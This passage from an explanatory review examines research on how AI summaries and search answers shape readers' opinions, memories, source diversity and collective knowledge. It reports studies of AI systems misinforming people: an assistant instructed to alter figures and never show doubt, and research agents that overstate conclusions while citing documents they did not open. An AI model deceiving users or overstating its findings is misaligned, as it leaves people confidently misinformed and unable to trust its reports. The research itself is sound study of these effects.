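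The comparison also depends on what the reader would have done otherwise. Melumad and Yun compared AI answers with web pages that people were asked to use, but in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, more than half of the searches that would have triggered an Overview ended without a click even when the Overview was hidden. An experiment that assigns people to read web pages therefore measures the loss for people who would have read them anyway, and provides little evidence about everyone else.

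### Opinions after a one-sided summary

Xu, Dash and colleagues tested how a one-sided summary affects readers' opinions by showing 2,004 people imitation search pages about four disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, others had one that stressed harms, and the control pages had none. The participants then reported their attitude to the issue, what they intended to do, and whether they supported related policies.

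The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference from the control group divided by the spread of people's answers. At a d of 0.25, the average person in one group scores higher than about 60% of the other group.

| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for policies | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

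Both kinds of summary moved readers' attitudes modestly towards the summary's position. The abstract reports the same for intentions and policy support, but only the summaries about harms clearly affected these. That does not establish that warnings are more persuasive than praise, because the effects of the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in size.

A summary about harms changed attitudes more when it appeared at the top of the page than in the middle (d = 0.17). Its position did not significantly affect intentions or policy support. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue and on people who trusted AI in general. Readers who know nothing else about a subject are also less able to tell what a summary has left out.

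The experiment compared a one-sided summary with no summary, so it does not show that AI text persuades people more than the same text from a person would. In the trials of spin in health news, slanted stories written by people also changed readers' answers. Participants gave their opinions right after seeing the page, and some of the change may have worn off within days. Real Overviews may also be more balanced than the one-sided summaries the researchers wrote.

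#### Whether the source can correct the first impression

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied people who read both a digest and its sources. They showed 278 people four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash, and asked how they felt about each one on a five-point scale. Half of the participants then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by some of the reviews, and the others read them in the opposite order. All participants rated the product again after each text. The team had rewritten the real summaries to create favourable and unfavourable versions, so some summaries contradicted the reviews.

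When people read the AI summary first, it moved their ratings in its direction by an average of about 0.9 points, compared with only about 0.4 points when they had already read the reviews. The reviews influenced ratings about equally whether people read them first or second. When the two texts disagreed, people kept the same rating after reading the summary in 46% of cases, but after reading the reviews in only 22.5%.

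These results are encouraging for anyone who opens the source after reading a digest, since the original text could still change their mind. However, most people find a complaint about a broken shutter easier to understand than the results section of a clinical trial. The participants were also given both texts, whereas most people who see an Overview don't open any links. The participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the AI summary, even where the summary had influenced them more. If people often underestimate this influence, they will understate how much they rely on digests when asked.

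### False beliefs and altered memories

A digest can also give readers a false belief about something they have seen for themselves. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian. Later, they gave some participants an accurate summary of the video and others a summary containing misleading information from an AI model. Everyone then took a test on the original video. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), the study had 331 participants, who read the summary 24 to 48 hours after the video.

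People who had read an accurate summary got 83.6% of the key details right, while those who had read a misleading one got 44.8% right. Telling participants that an AI had written the summary made no difference, and neither did their trust in AI or their experience with it. In the opinion experiment, by contrast, people who trusted AI were more easily swayed. People trying to remember a video may have stopped thinking about where a detail came from, so their view of AI did not matter.

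People who had read an accurate summary scored 84% for accuracy, and a separate group who had read a misleading one scored 45%. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes this as a fall in accuracy, but the figures don't compare the same people before and after. An accurate summary probably refreshes people's memory of the video, in which case part of the 39-point gap is a benefit of accurate summaries. A third group with no summary would show how much the misleading summaries lowered accuracy.

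The size of the gap also does not measure how often AI summaries mislead people in this way. Sim, Eiger and Kohno had models summarise videos in a separate test and found mostly omissions. According to 商傳媒, 95% of the summaries did not mention that the car had hit the pedestrian. Leaving out an event may affect memory differently from inventing a detail. Models also summarise text more reliably than this, so the error rate should not be applied to digests of articles.

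Two other experiments found similar effects with written material. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), reports that errors in such reports distorted people's memory and view of the incident. Two safeguards gave partial protection. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which people read an article and some then discussed it with a chatbot that introduced false details. Those who talked to that chatbot had more false memories than participants in any other condition, and they remembered fewer of the true points.

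The memory experiments seem to conflict with the one on product reviews, in which people who had read the originals first were harder to sway. Timing may explain the difference, because the shoppers read both texts in one sitting and the reviews were still fresh when they reached the summary. The people who had watched the accident video saw the summary at least a day later, when they could no longer recall every detail clearly. If timing is the reason, having once read a paper gives limited protection against a wrong digest of it months later, and the reader would need to open the paper again.

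*Overreliance* on a digest can therefore improve or damage a person's knowledge, depending on whether the digest is right. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) tested both possibilities with about 900 people who answered questions about videos. A truthful AI assistant made their answers more accurate. Another group used an assistant that the researchers had instructed to deceive, for example by changing "100 people" to "250 people", and never to express doubt. Their accuracy fell by up to 32 percentage points, but they remained as confident as before.

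Real products are not normally designed to deceive, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the cited pages rarely contradicted the AI Overviews they audited. On simple factual questions, most people who trust an Overview probably end up better informed than if they had read nothing. The minority who receive a false claim may feel no less sure of it, so they have little to prompt them to open the source.

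## Whether digests narrow the range of sources and views

Even an accurate digest can give readers a narrower picture than its sources would. Researchers use "diversity" to mean four different things, so whether a digest narrows the picture depends on which meaning they use.

Digests could narrow four things. The first is the range of topics a reader sees, for example whether someone searching for election news also comes across a story about hospitals. The second is the range of sources a digest cites. The third is the range of positions it reports on a disputed question, which shrinks when it leaves out the researchers who doubt that a drug works, or softens an article's partisan stance as the browsers in Xia and colleagues' audit did. The fourth is how much readers differ from one another in what they know.

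A digest can widen the range of topics a person reads about while narrowing the range of views. Suppose everyone in a town used to choose two news stories a day to read, and now they all read the same summary of ten. Each person reads about more topics than before, but everyone reads about the same ten stories, and the summary probably leaves out the disagreements within each one.

### The Washington Post experiment

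The best evidence on the range of topics comes from a randomised experiment that The Washington Post ran before launching its AI search tool. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's site between 1 October and 7 November 2024. Of these, 26,639 saw the usual list of articles. The other 10,922 also saw an AI answer above the list, with links to up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

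A program sorted the archive into 58 news topics and estimated how much of each article dealt with each one. Lee and colleagues then added up the articles each reader opened and the AI answers that appeared on the reader's screen. They counted an answer as one article, with the average topic mix of the articles it cited. If pᵢ is the share of a reader's total that went to topic i, the effective number of topics is

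exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Someone who reads equally about four topics scores 4, but would score 1.8 if one of the four made up 85% of their reading.

Lee and colleagues also measured "shared information", meaning consumption of the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers.

| Measure | Ordinary search | AI answers, counting answers and articles | AI answers, counting articles only |
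|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| Readers who met a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Share of reading on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |

AI answers raised shared information by 69%. They also spread each reader's attention over about one more topic and shifted it towards less popular ones. Both results are possible because readers consumed more of everything, and their consumption of the other 44 topics grew even faster. Pairs of readers also had more in common. Lee and colleagues welcome this because public debate needs some common ground. But if an answer contains a mistake or omits an objection, this overlap leads readers to make the same errors.

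The last column of the table shows that the gains came mostly from the answers themselves. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, the number of topics per reader did not change significantly, and slightly fewer people came across a shared topic. Only the shift away from the most popular topics remained, and it was smaller.

The size of the gains therefore depends on how much an AI answer should count relative to an article. AI answers made up 42% of the information that Lee and colleagues credited to readers in the AI group, but the answers added only 126 words per reader, compared with 1,827 words in the articles those readers opened. Some of the extra breadth also comes from the averaging itself, because a mix of five articles usually covers more topics than any one of them. When Lee and colleagues counted each answer as half an article, the gain in topics per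 reader fell from 0.97 to 0.61.

The figures for topics per reader also exclude readers who consumed fewer than two items. An answer counted as an item even if the reader opened nothing, so 61% of the AI group remained but only 30% of the other group. The remaining readers in the two groups may therefore differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented. The newspaper did not disclose the code it used to assign readers, but the groups looked similar before their first search, and adjusting for the small differences barely changed the results.

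The experiment also did not measure two of the four kinds of diversity. Every article came from one newspaper, so the results cannot show whether AI search across the web favours a few publishers. An answer about immigration counted as "immigration" whether it reported one side of the argument or both. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answers may "obscure disagreement", but they could not check this because they inferred an answer's topics mainly from the articles it cited.

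### The variety of claims in model answers

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) examined the claims in AI answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons and historical events in 12 countries. They phrased each request in 200 ways, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and used a program to group claims with the same meaning. They then applied the formula from the Post experiment, with distinct claims in place of topics, and compared the models with the top 40 pages from a Google search.

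Every model produced less varied claims than the search pages did. GPT-5 came closest, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic. The search pages had 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the method underestimates the variety of the search pages.

However, the gap in variety between models' answers and search results has been closing. Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 was among those with the largest gains. The study includes no models from 2026, so the newest systems may have narrowed the gap further. Letting models retrieve web pages before answering closed about 30% of the average gap. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more and so repeat the same familiar statements.

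Retrieval helped most for topics about the United States and a few other large countries, where the search had found more varied pages. Wright and colleagues also compared the answers with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The answers contained significantly more of the English articles' content than of the local articles' content for five of eight countries, and the reverse was true for none. An English-speaking reader who asks about an event in another country will therefore tend to get the version already available in English.

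These figures describe what a whole population could learn, because no single reader opens 40 pages or asks a question in 200 ways. Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed that many people would not have opened even one page, so a model's answer may still give them more variety than they would have seen without it. A false claim also adds as much to the variety score as a true one, so a higher score doesn't mean better information.

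A reader can recover some of the missing variety by asking for it. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish what a model offers by default from what it can produce on request. When they asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they got only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. Asking for several answers, or for alternatives, brought out more variety, but not all that was missing. And a reader who has no idea that two research teams disagree won't know to ask for the other view.

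### Which papers models choose to cite

Models also tend to pick sources that are already well known. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that in experiments by Algaba and colleagues, reference lists written by models strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious journals. Human authors do this too, but the models did it more. The invented references that credited prominent researchers suggest the same tendency.

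*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models and people sentence by sentence. The researchers took 1,746 papers on language technology, removed each sentence that cited other work, and had six models write a replacement with the same number of references. The models were given the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading and some details of the paper. They chose more highly cited papers than the original authors had, especially where the new sentence supported the cited work. In those sentences, the papers one model chose had about 4.5 times as many citations as those the original authors chose.

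The models also chose older works than the authors did, whereas Algaba and colleagues had found a preference for recent work. This could be partly because the models' training ended before the 1,746 papers appeared, so the models could not know the newest research. But the difference remained when Liu and colleagues considered only works that the models could have known. Both studies therefore found that models favor well-known work, but their findings on age conflict.

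The replacement sentences were also less critical. The original authors contrasted their work with the cited paper, or disagreed with it, in 19% of sentences, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. The models turned criticism into support in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, but support into criticism in only 3.6% to 7.6%. Limited context would not explain this imbalance, although a model that sees only two neighbouring sentences may not be able to tell that the author meant to criticise. Giving one of the models, GPT-5.1, live web search made almost no difference.

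The models cited more widely than people in one respect. Authors cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7% to 10% of their citations, while at most 1.6% of the models' citations were to those same people. An author who uses a model's suggestions may discover researchers outside their own circle, though mostly famous ones.

If different companies' models favoured different sources, readers could compensate by using several models. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested whether they do, using 120 real papers on one machine learning technique. Each of eleven models from three companies repeatedly received 30 randomly chosen papers from this set and wrote a short text citing at most ten. The models saw the real titles and abstracts but false author names and dates, and no citation counts, so they could not simply pick the famous papers.

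The twelve most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with 15.6% expected by chance. The models largely cited the same papers disproportionately, and the overlap was almost as great between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Even the best combination of models removed less than half of the excess concentration.

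Eight human experts who chose from the same lists showed no detectable shared preference, but one of them did 41 of the 53 tasks, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general. The models may also have preferred the same papers because those papers were better. They showed this preference only when limited to ten papers, since without the limit they cited most of the list and showed no preference. Most digests have room for even fewer. Two people who ask different companies' systems about the same subject may therefore read much the same selection of sources and mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

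### Three ways to summarise ten studies

Suppose eight studies found that a drug relieves back pain and two found that it doesn't. A digest might state that "studies find" the drug works, that "most studies find" it works, or that eight of ten studies found a benefit and two did not.

All three statements are true, but they support different expectations. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple way to compare them. For a reader who starts with no idea how often such studies succeed, and then learns that s out of n did, the chance that the next one will succeed is

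(s + 1)/(n + 2).

| Wording | What the reader may assume | Chance that the next study finds a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| "Studies find" | All ten agree | 92% |
| "Most studies find" | Between six and nine agree | 58% to 83% |
| Eight to two | Eight agree | 75% |

Readers do not make this calculation in their heads, but it shows how much information the wording leaves out. Someone who reads "studies find" has reason to expect a failure about one time in twelve, compared with one in four for someone who reads the count. "Most" at least implies that there are exceptions, but it can mean anything from a narrow majority to near unanimity. Readers can learn only from the count that there are two particular studies they could look up.

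A digest could cite any of the eight for "studies find" and leave out the two dissenting studies without making a quotation error, much as the critical papers were neglected in Greenberg's citation network.

A count of studies can also mislead. If the eight studies that found a benefit had 50 patients each and the two that did not had 1,000 each, five-sixths of the patients were in studies that found no benefit. A better digest would report that eight small studies found a benefit but the two largest did not. This takes only a few more words, but the writer has to know the size of each study.

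### Whether the minority position reaches the digest

Researchers can directly test summaries of public opinion by comparing them with every opinion that went into them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used 1,000 written opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Eighteen models then summarised the opinions, and a program trained on human ratings scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

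Minority opinions scored slightly lower with every model, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. When the researchers divided the opinions at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so the difference in group size alone does not explain the lower scores. Some participants who thought they were in a minority had expressed common views, but the researchers still found gaps of 0.03 to 0.04 when they used a program to identify unusual opinions instead.

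An average gap could mean that summaries slightly underrepresent every minority opinion or that they omit a few. The program's scores also matched individual human ratings only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.48). The results therefore suggest that summaries have a small, consistent bias, not that they remove dissent entirely. Even a small bias could matter if it recurs whenever people summarise earlier summaries, which mathematical models can explore.

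One remedy is to check a summary against how often each opinion occurs. In *REFER* (2025), one model estimates these frequencies, another compares the summary with them, and a third revises the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that this kind of method can improve the coverage of minority opinions with larger models but is less reliable with smaller ones, which may get the frequencies wrong.

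Conflicting evidence is harder to summarise than conflicting opinions, because the writer has to judge which side has the better case. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a drug recall in which the manufacturer blamed an impurity on an outside supplier, while government investigators traced it to the manufacturer's own plant. A model's summary gave only the manufacturer's account, so a reader would not have learned that anyone disputed it.

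Models can also make the opposite mistake and exaggerate a disagreement. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 3,602 medical and biological questions, each with two to four abstracts. In 780 cases the studies really conflicted, and human reviewers had chosen the conclusion with the stronger evidence. When asked to classify these conflicts, the models wrongly treated 34.9% as differences that the study conditions could explain. But when asked to answer the question, they often did not take a side. Even when the models were told to choose, their main conclusions matched the reviewers' in only 4% to 34% of cases, depending on the model. An automatic analysis attributed 69% of failures to not committing to a main conclusion.

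In the back pain example, this would be like writing that "the evidence is mixed". A reader might take that to mean five studies against five, which lowers the chance in the table to 50%. The summary still reflects the dissenting studies, but makes them seem to carry as much weight as the other eight. Hedging can be reasonable, though. In one of the test questions, some studies in rats found that a hormone stimulates the release of a kidney enzyme, and others found that the hormone inhibits it. The reviewers chose inhibition, but a cautious scientist who had read only the abstracts might also have declined to choose.

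Longer AI reports err more often towards overconfidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined reports from seven systems that search for documents and write up the results. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole is weaker or narrower than the conclusion implies. For example, one report advised that AI systems should protect what they have learned with flexible limits and never by freezing parts of the model, although some of the documents it cited described successful uses of freezing.

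In every test, the system smoothed at least 22% of its conclusions enough to mislead, and the figure reached 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A language model made these judgements, and a human annotator who checked a sample agreed with only 62% of the serious cases it flagged, so the true rates may be lower. Systems were especially likely to smooth their conclusions when asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because such questions prompt them to pick one.

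The difference in tasks may explain why these systems overstated their conclusions while Zhang's models hedged. Zhang's models were given the conflicting abstracts, whereas the report-writing systems often worked from short search extracts. Two that Singha Roy and colleagues examined more closely had opened only 19% and 2% of the documents they cited. If a system never opened a paper, it could not report a dissenting result from the paper's body.

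Singha Roy and colleagues then gave these two systems the full text of the documents and told them to match their conclusions to the strength of the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for one system and from 61% to 25% for the other. Making only one of these changes helped much less.

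## Mathematical models of chains, shared errors and shared summarisers

Experiments and audits follow a digest for a few steps or a few weeks. Nobody has been able to observe how public knowledge changes when most people rely on digests for decades, so forecasts that long have to come from mathematical models. These models can also show which assumptions matter most.

### Chains of reporters and independent witnesses

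Ten years after Locke's essay appeared, the English clergyman George Hooper calculated how much testimony weakens with repetition. *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699) measures belief in money. Suppose a messenger tells you that a ship has come in with £1,200 of yours, and you would give up £200 to insure against the news being false. His report is then worth £1,000 to you, or five-sixths of what certainty would be worth. If he is only repeating what an equally reliable man told him, his report is worth five-sixths of five-sixths, or about 69% of the full sum.

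If each of n people in a chain has reliability r, the report arrives with reliability rⁿ. Five people who are each 90% reliable give 0.9⁵, or 59%. Hooper pointed out that the same calculation gives the present value of money due in the future. At 6% interest, a sum payable in 12 years is worth half as much today. Similarly, a report that loses the same proportion of its reliability with each person is as likely to be wrong as right after 12 people. At 1% interest, or about 1% lost per person, it reaches that point after 70 people. The quality of each step can therefore matter more than the number of steps. For example, 40 steps at 99% reliability lose less than five steps at 90%.

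The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that nobody repairs a mistake. In the transmission experiments, however, the first few steps usually lost the most information.

Witnesses who each know the facts for themselves have the opposite effect. If two of them are each five-sixths reliable, you lack good evidence only if both fail, which happens one time in 36. With k independent witnesses, the certainty is

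1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

Hooper combined the two rules. A story that has passed through 12 hands may have only an even chance of being true, but if ten separate chains like this agree, the probability rises to 1,023 in 1,024.

His figure of 35/36 for two witnesses is right if an unreliable witness knows nothing, but slightly too high if such a witness gives a wrong answer. Suppose each witness answers a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in six, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. When two witnesses agree, the chance that they are right is 25/26. Agreement still helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent, but ten people who all heard the story from the same chain are no more reliable than one.

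Hooper also distinguished trust in a whole report from trust in one part of it. If a report of six facts has a five-sixths chance of being free of error, and an error would affect only one fact, each fact has a 35 in 36 chance of being right. In the audits of AI digests, error rates were likewise lower per sentence than per summary.

### A thousand readers of one digest

Suppose 1,000 people each read a study alone to find out whether a drug works, and each has a 10% chance of misunderstanding it. About 100 will be wrong, and because their errors are independent, the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. The majority is practically certain to be right, so anyone who misunderstood the study can discover the mistake by asking others.

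Now suppose that all 1,000 read the same digest instead, that it has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that they all believe it. The average number of people who are wrong is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that nobody is wrong and a 10% chance that everybody is. If everybody is wrong, asking other readers only confirms the mistake. An audit that reports average accuracy would give the two situations the same score.

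Most real cases lie in between, because people use several digests and some read further. If any two readers' errors have a correlation of c, then n readers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones when they pool their answers. A correlation of just 0.1 reduces 1,000 readers to the equivalent of ten.

Using several systems helps if they make different mistakes. If five digests each serve 200 of the readers, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that most readers are misinformed falls from 10% with a single digest to 0.9%. Alemohammad and colleagues found that models from different companies favour the same papers, which suggests that the real benefit is smaller. They studied which papers the models cited, not whether the models made the same factual mistakes, so it is unknown how much smaller the benefit is.

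### The chance that somebody notices

The number of people who read the same text also affects the chance that somebody catches a mistake in it. Suppose 1% of readers open the source, close to the rate at which Pew's participants clicked a source cited in an AI Overview. Suppose also that half of those who open it notice the error. Each reader then has a 0.5% chance of finding it. If 1,000 people read the same text, the chance that at least one of them finds the error is

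1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

If a system writes a separate digest for one person, the chance is 0.5%.

This calculation is an illustration, and only the 1% figure is based on data. It assumes that readers act independently and that anyone who finds a shared error can get it corrected for everyone. If all 1,000 readers see the same error, the 200th would, on average, be the first to find it, and a prompt correction would protect most of the others. If each reader instead receives a personal digest with its own mistake, about five would notice and the other 995 would remain misled.

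The result for the shared text is sensitive to the last assumption. If only one finder in ten gets a correction made, the 99.3% falls to 39%. It also falls to 39% if only one in twenty readers who open the source notices the error, instead of one in two. The rate could easily be that low for omissions and lost hedges.

If one AI system leaves the same caveat out of 1,000 personal digests and five readers notice, each may think the error is isolated. The company running the system could detect the pattern by comparing their complaints.

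### An AI system that learns from the people it informs

So far, the digest has been a fixed text, but AI systems learn from what people write, and people increasingly write what they have learned from AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop.

In their model, everyone tries to estimate an unknown number, such as the average effect of a drug. Each person starts with one independent measurement, and all the measurements are equally good. The best possible estimate is the simple average of these measurements, which serves as the benchmark.

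Nobody sees all the measurements, so people learn by talking. In each round, they replace their own estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to:

pᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t).

Here pⱼ(t) is person j's estimate in round t, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives it. Economists call this the DeGroot model. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, the estimates converge on a consensus. The consensus is a weighted average of the original measurements, and the weights are usually unequal because people with many listeners count for more.

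Acemoglu and colleagues then add an AI aggregator. It averages people's current estimates, giving person j a training weight αⱼ, and blends the result with its previous answer a(t):

a(t + 1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ) Σⱼ αⱼ pⱼ(t).

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old answer that the AI keeps, so a low ρ means fast updating. Each person now gives the AI's answer a weight of βᵢ and gives the rest to other people:

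pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t).

The *learning gap* is the distance between the final consensus and the benchmark. The AI improves learning if this gap is smaller with the AI than without it.

#### Why fast updating is risky

The main results concern a society with a majority and a minority, where people mostly talk within their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and two people are 50 times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. The majority holds 67% of the measurements, so it should have 67% of the influence on the consensus. Without AI it has 80%, because members of the minority listen to the majority more than the majority listens to them.

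The next case has an AI whose training weights match the sizes of the groups, which seems fair. One group gives the AI a weight of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.05. Acemoglu and colleagues' formula gives the following results for an AI that keeps 5% of its old answer in each round and for one that keeps 95%.

| Group that relies heavily on AI | Majority's influence, fast updating | Majority's influence, slow updating |
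|---|---|---|
| Minority | 93% | 77% |
| Majority | 30% | 58% |

Both results for fast updating are further from 67% than the 80% without AI, and both results for slow updating are closer. In the first row, the majority mostly listens to itself, so its estimate hardly moves. The AI tracks that estimate and passes it to the minority, whose measurements soon stop affecting the estimates. In the second row, the majority's measurements stop having an effect in the same way.

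A designer who knew exactly who relied on the AI could adjust the training weights to compensate. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a designer who doesn't know this, or exactly how separate the groups are. They prove that some range of training weights improves learning in all the societies they consider if the AI's updating speed, ρ, is below a threshold, but that no range does if ρ is above it.

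Slow updating looks good in this model partly because the true answer never changes. The AI forms its first answer from the original measurements, before people have influenced one another, and an AI that updates slowly keeps much of that answer. If the facts changed, it would also keep outdated answers.

#### Majority and minority groups

If both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice as large, giving the majority more than 80% of the weight in training always makes learning worse, and the harm grows as the groups become more separate. Wright and colleagues found that models' answers tilt towards English-language accounts, which may be a real example of such an imbalance.

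Giving the minority extra weight is an unreliable remedy. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when people rely on the AI only a little, giving the minority more than half the weight helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. In a well-mixed society there is little imbalance to correct, so the adjustment overshoots. In a highly segregated society, the groups talk too little to correct the AI's tilt towards the minority.

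#### Local aggregators

Acemoglu and colleagues compare the single AI with two specialised ones. The model now has two topics, and each group has direct information about only one of them. Each specialised AI learns about its topic only from the group with that information, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Learning about both topics is then better than with no AI. If a single AI with one set of training weights replaces the two, learning about at least one topic gets worse, because weights that suit one topic are wrong for the other.

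The model comes close to assuming this advantage, since somebody has already told each specialised AI whom to learn from. In practice, much of the difficulty is finding out who knows the subject. A search engine also differs from the single AI in the model because it retrieves new pages for every question. It works more like a local aggregator if it finds the studies themselves, and more like the global one if it finds whatever most websites repeat.

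### When accurate advice reduces public knowledge

In the averaging model, people start with their own measurements, which take no effort to get. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask whether people will still make the effort to learn when an AI gives them good advice.

They distinguish general knowledge, which everyone can share, from knowledge about one person's situation. A doctor needs both, and in the model, knowing about a particular patient is worthless without understanding the disease. A doctor who works hard on a case learns about the patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to general medical knowledge. Each doctor's contribution is too small to affect that doctor's own results, so doctors ignore it when deciding how hard to work.

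The AI in the model advises the doctor on the individual case, so the doctor makes better decisions with less effort. But less effort also means that the doctor adds less to the general knowledge that the next generation of doctors will need.

Let X be the precision of general knowledge (one divided by the variance of the remaining error), N the precision that one generation's effort adds, and S the new uncertainty that arises because the world changes. The precision that the next generation inherits, X′, is given by

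1/X′ = 1/(X + N) + S.

For example, if X and N are both 4 and S is 1/8, X stays at 4. If AI advice halves effort, reducing N to 2, X falls to 3.4 after one generation and would settle at about 3.1 if effort fell no further. But in the model effort falls further, because learning about a case is less useful when general knowledge is poorer.

Whether this spiral can end in total collapse depends on how strongly people react to changes in the reward for effort. Economists call this *elasticity*, and its critical value in this model is 4. At that value, a 10% fall in the reward makes people cut their effort by about a third.

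The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain general knowledge, X, with the effort people make when X is very low. If X falls to a hundredth of its value, the effort needed falls to a ten-thousandth. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people make falls to a hundredth, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to a millionth, which is far too little, and knowledge declines to zero.

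When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge but does not create a trap. Above 4, a society keeps a high level of knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. More accurate AI raises this starting requirement, and beyond a certain accuracy every society in the model loses all its general knowledge.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that, under a technical condition, long-run welfare peaks at some level of AI accuracy and falls if accuracy rises further. They consider deliberately making AI advice less precise to protect the incentive to learn. Better sharing of general knowledge always raises welfare, but its protection against collapse grows slowly. In very large communities, the highest AI accuracy that avoids collapse grows with the logarithm of the community's size, so squaring the size only doubles it.

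An AI digest can have both effects in this model. A summary that makes published studies easier to find and use improves the sharing of general knowledge. An answer fitted to one person's situation removes that person's reason to look further. This could also harm other readers, because people who open a source for their own purposes sometimes find an error and get it corrected for everyone. In the detection arithmetic, if the share of readers who open the source fell from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that any of 1,000 readers would catch an error would drop from 99.3% to 39%.

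### Objections to the knowledge-collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that people have too little incentive to produce public knowledge but doubt that collapse is likely. They argue that the model fixes the kinds of knowledge in advance. If AI makes some skills less useful while creating new ones, such as judging a machine's output, the model includes only the loss. It cannot be used to determine whether the new skills would make up for the old ones.

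A more serious objection is that AI can add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. AI can also help people contribute more with the same effort, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Either effect could make general knowledge grow as AI improves.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar partly anticipate this objection. In an extension of their model, AI generates some knowledge without human effort, so the stock of knowledge never falls to zero. They say their other conclusions still hold as long as this knowledge is not a perfect substitute for human effort. The objection therefore weakens the prediction of total collapse more than the claim that people will contribute less.

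Kallel and El Louadi also object that the result depends on an elasticity nobody has measured. It probably varies between occupations, which a single value for the whole economy hides. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to consider, so they are unlikely to cut their effort by a third when its reward falls by a tenth. Somebody answering strangers' questions on a website has fewer reasons to keep up their effort.

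Their historical objection is weaker. They note that people have predicted intellectual decline from every major information technology since Socrates criticised writing, and have usually been wrong. But they acknowledge that writing and printing stored and spread the results of reasoning, whereas AI can replace some of the reasoning itself. Their practical objection is stronger. No company has a reason to make its own product less accurate, and countries would struggle to agree on a limit or enforce it.

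Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everybody in the model lives for one period and has the same motives. Real societies have overlapping generations. They include experienced people, like grandmothers in many families, who devote much of their effort to passing on knowledge. AI advice does not remove their reason to do this. Adding even a few such people to the model rules out zero knowledge as an end point.

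In the numerical example above, suppose everyone else stops contributing, but a small group of experts keeps N at 0.1, a fortieth of its original value of 4. General knowledge would then settle at about 0.85, roughly a fifth of its original level. Robbins is right that a few dedicated people can prevent collapse, but they would not prevent a large decline. Robbins's answer also assumes that institutions continue to train and pay new experts. Thiemo Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, doubts that markets will ensure this, because they reward private predictions more than validation and replication.

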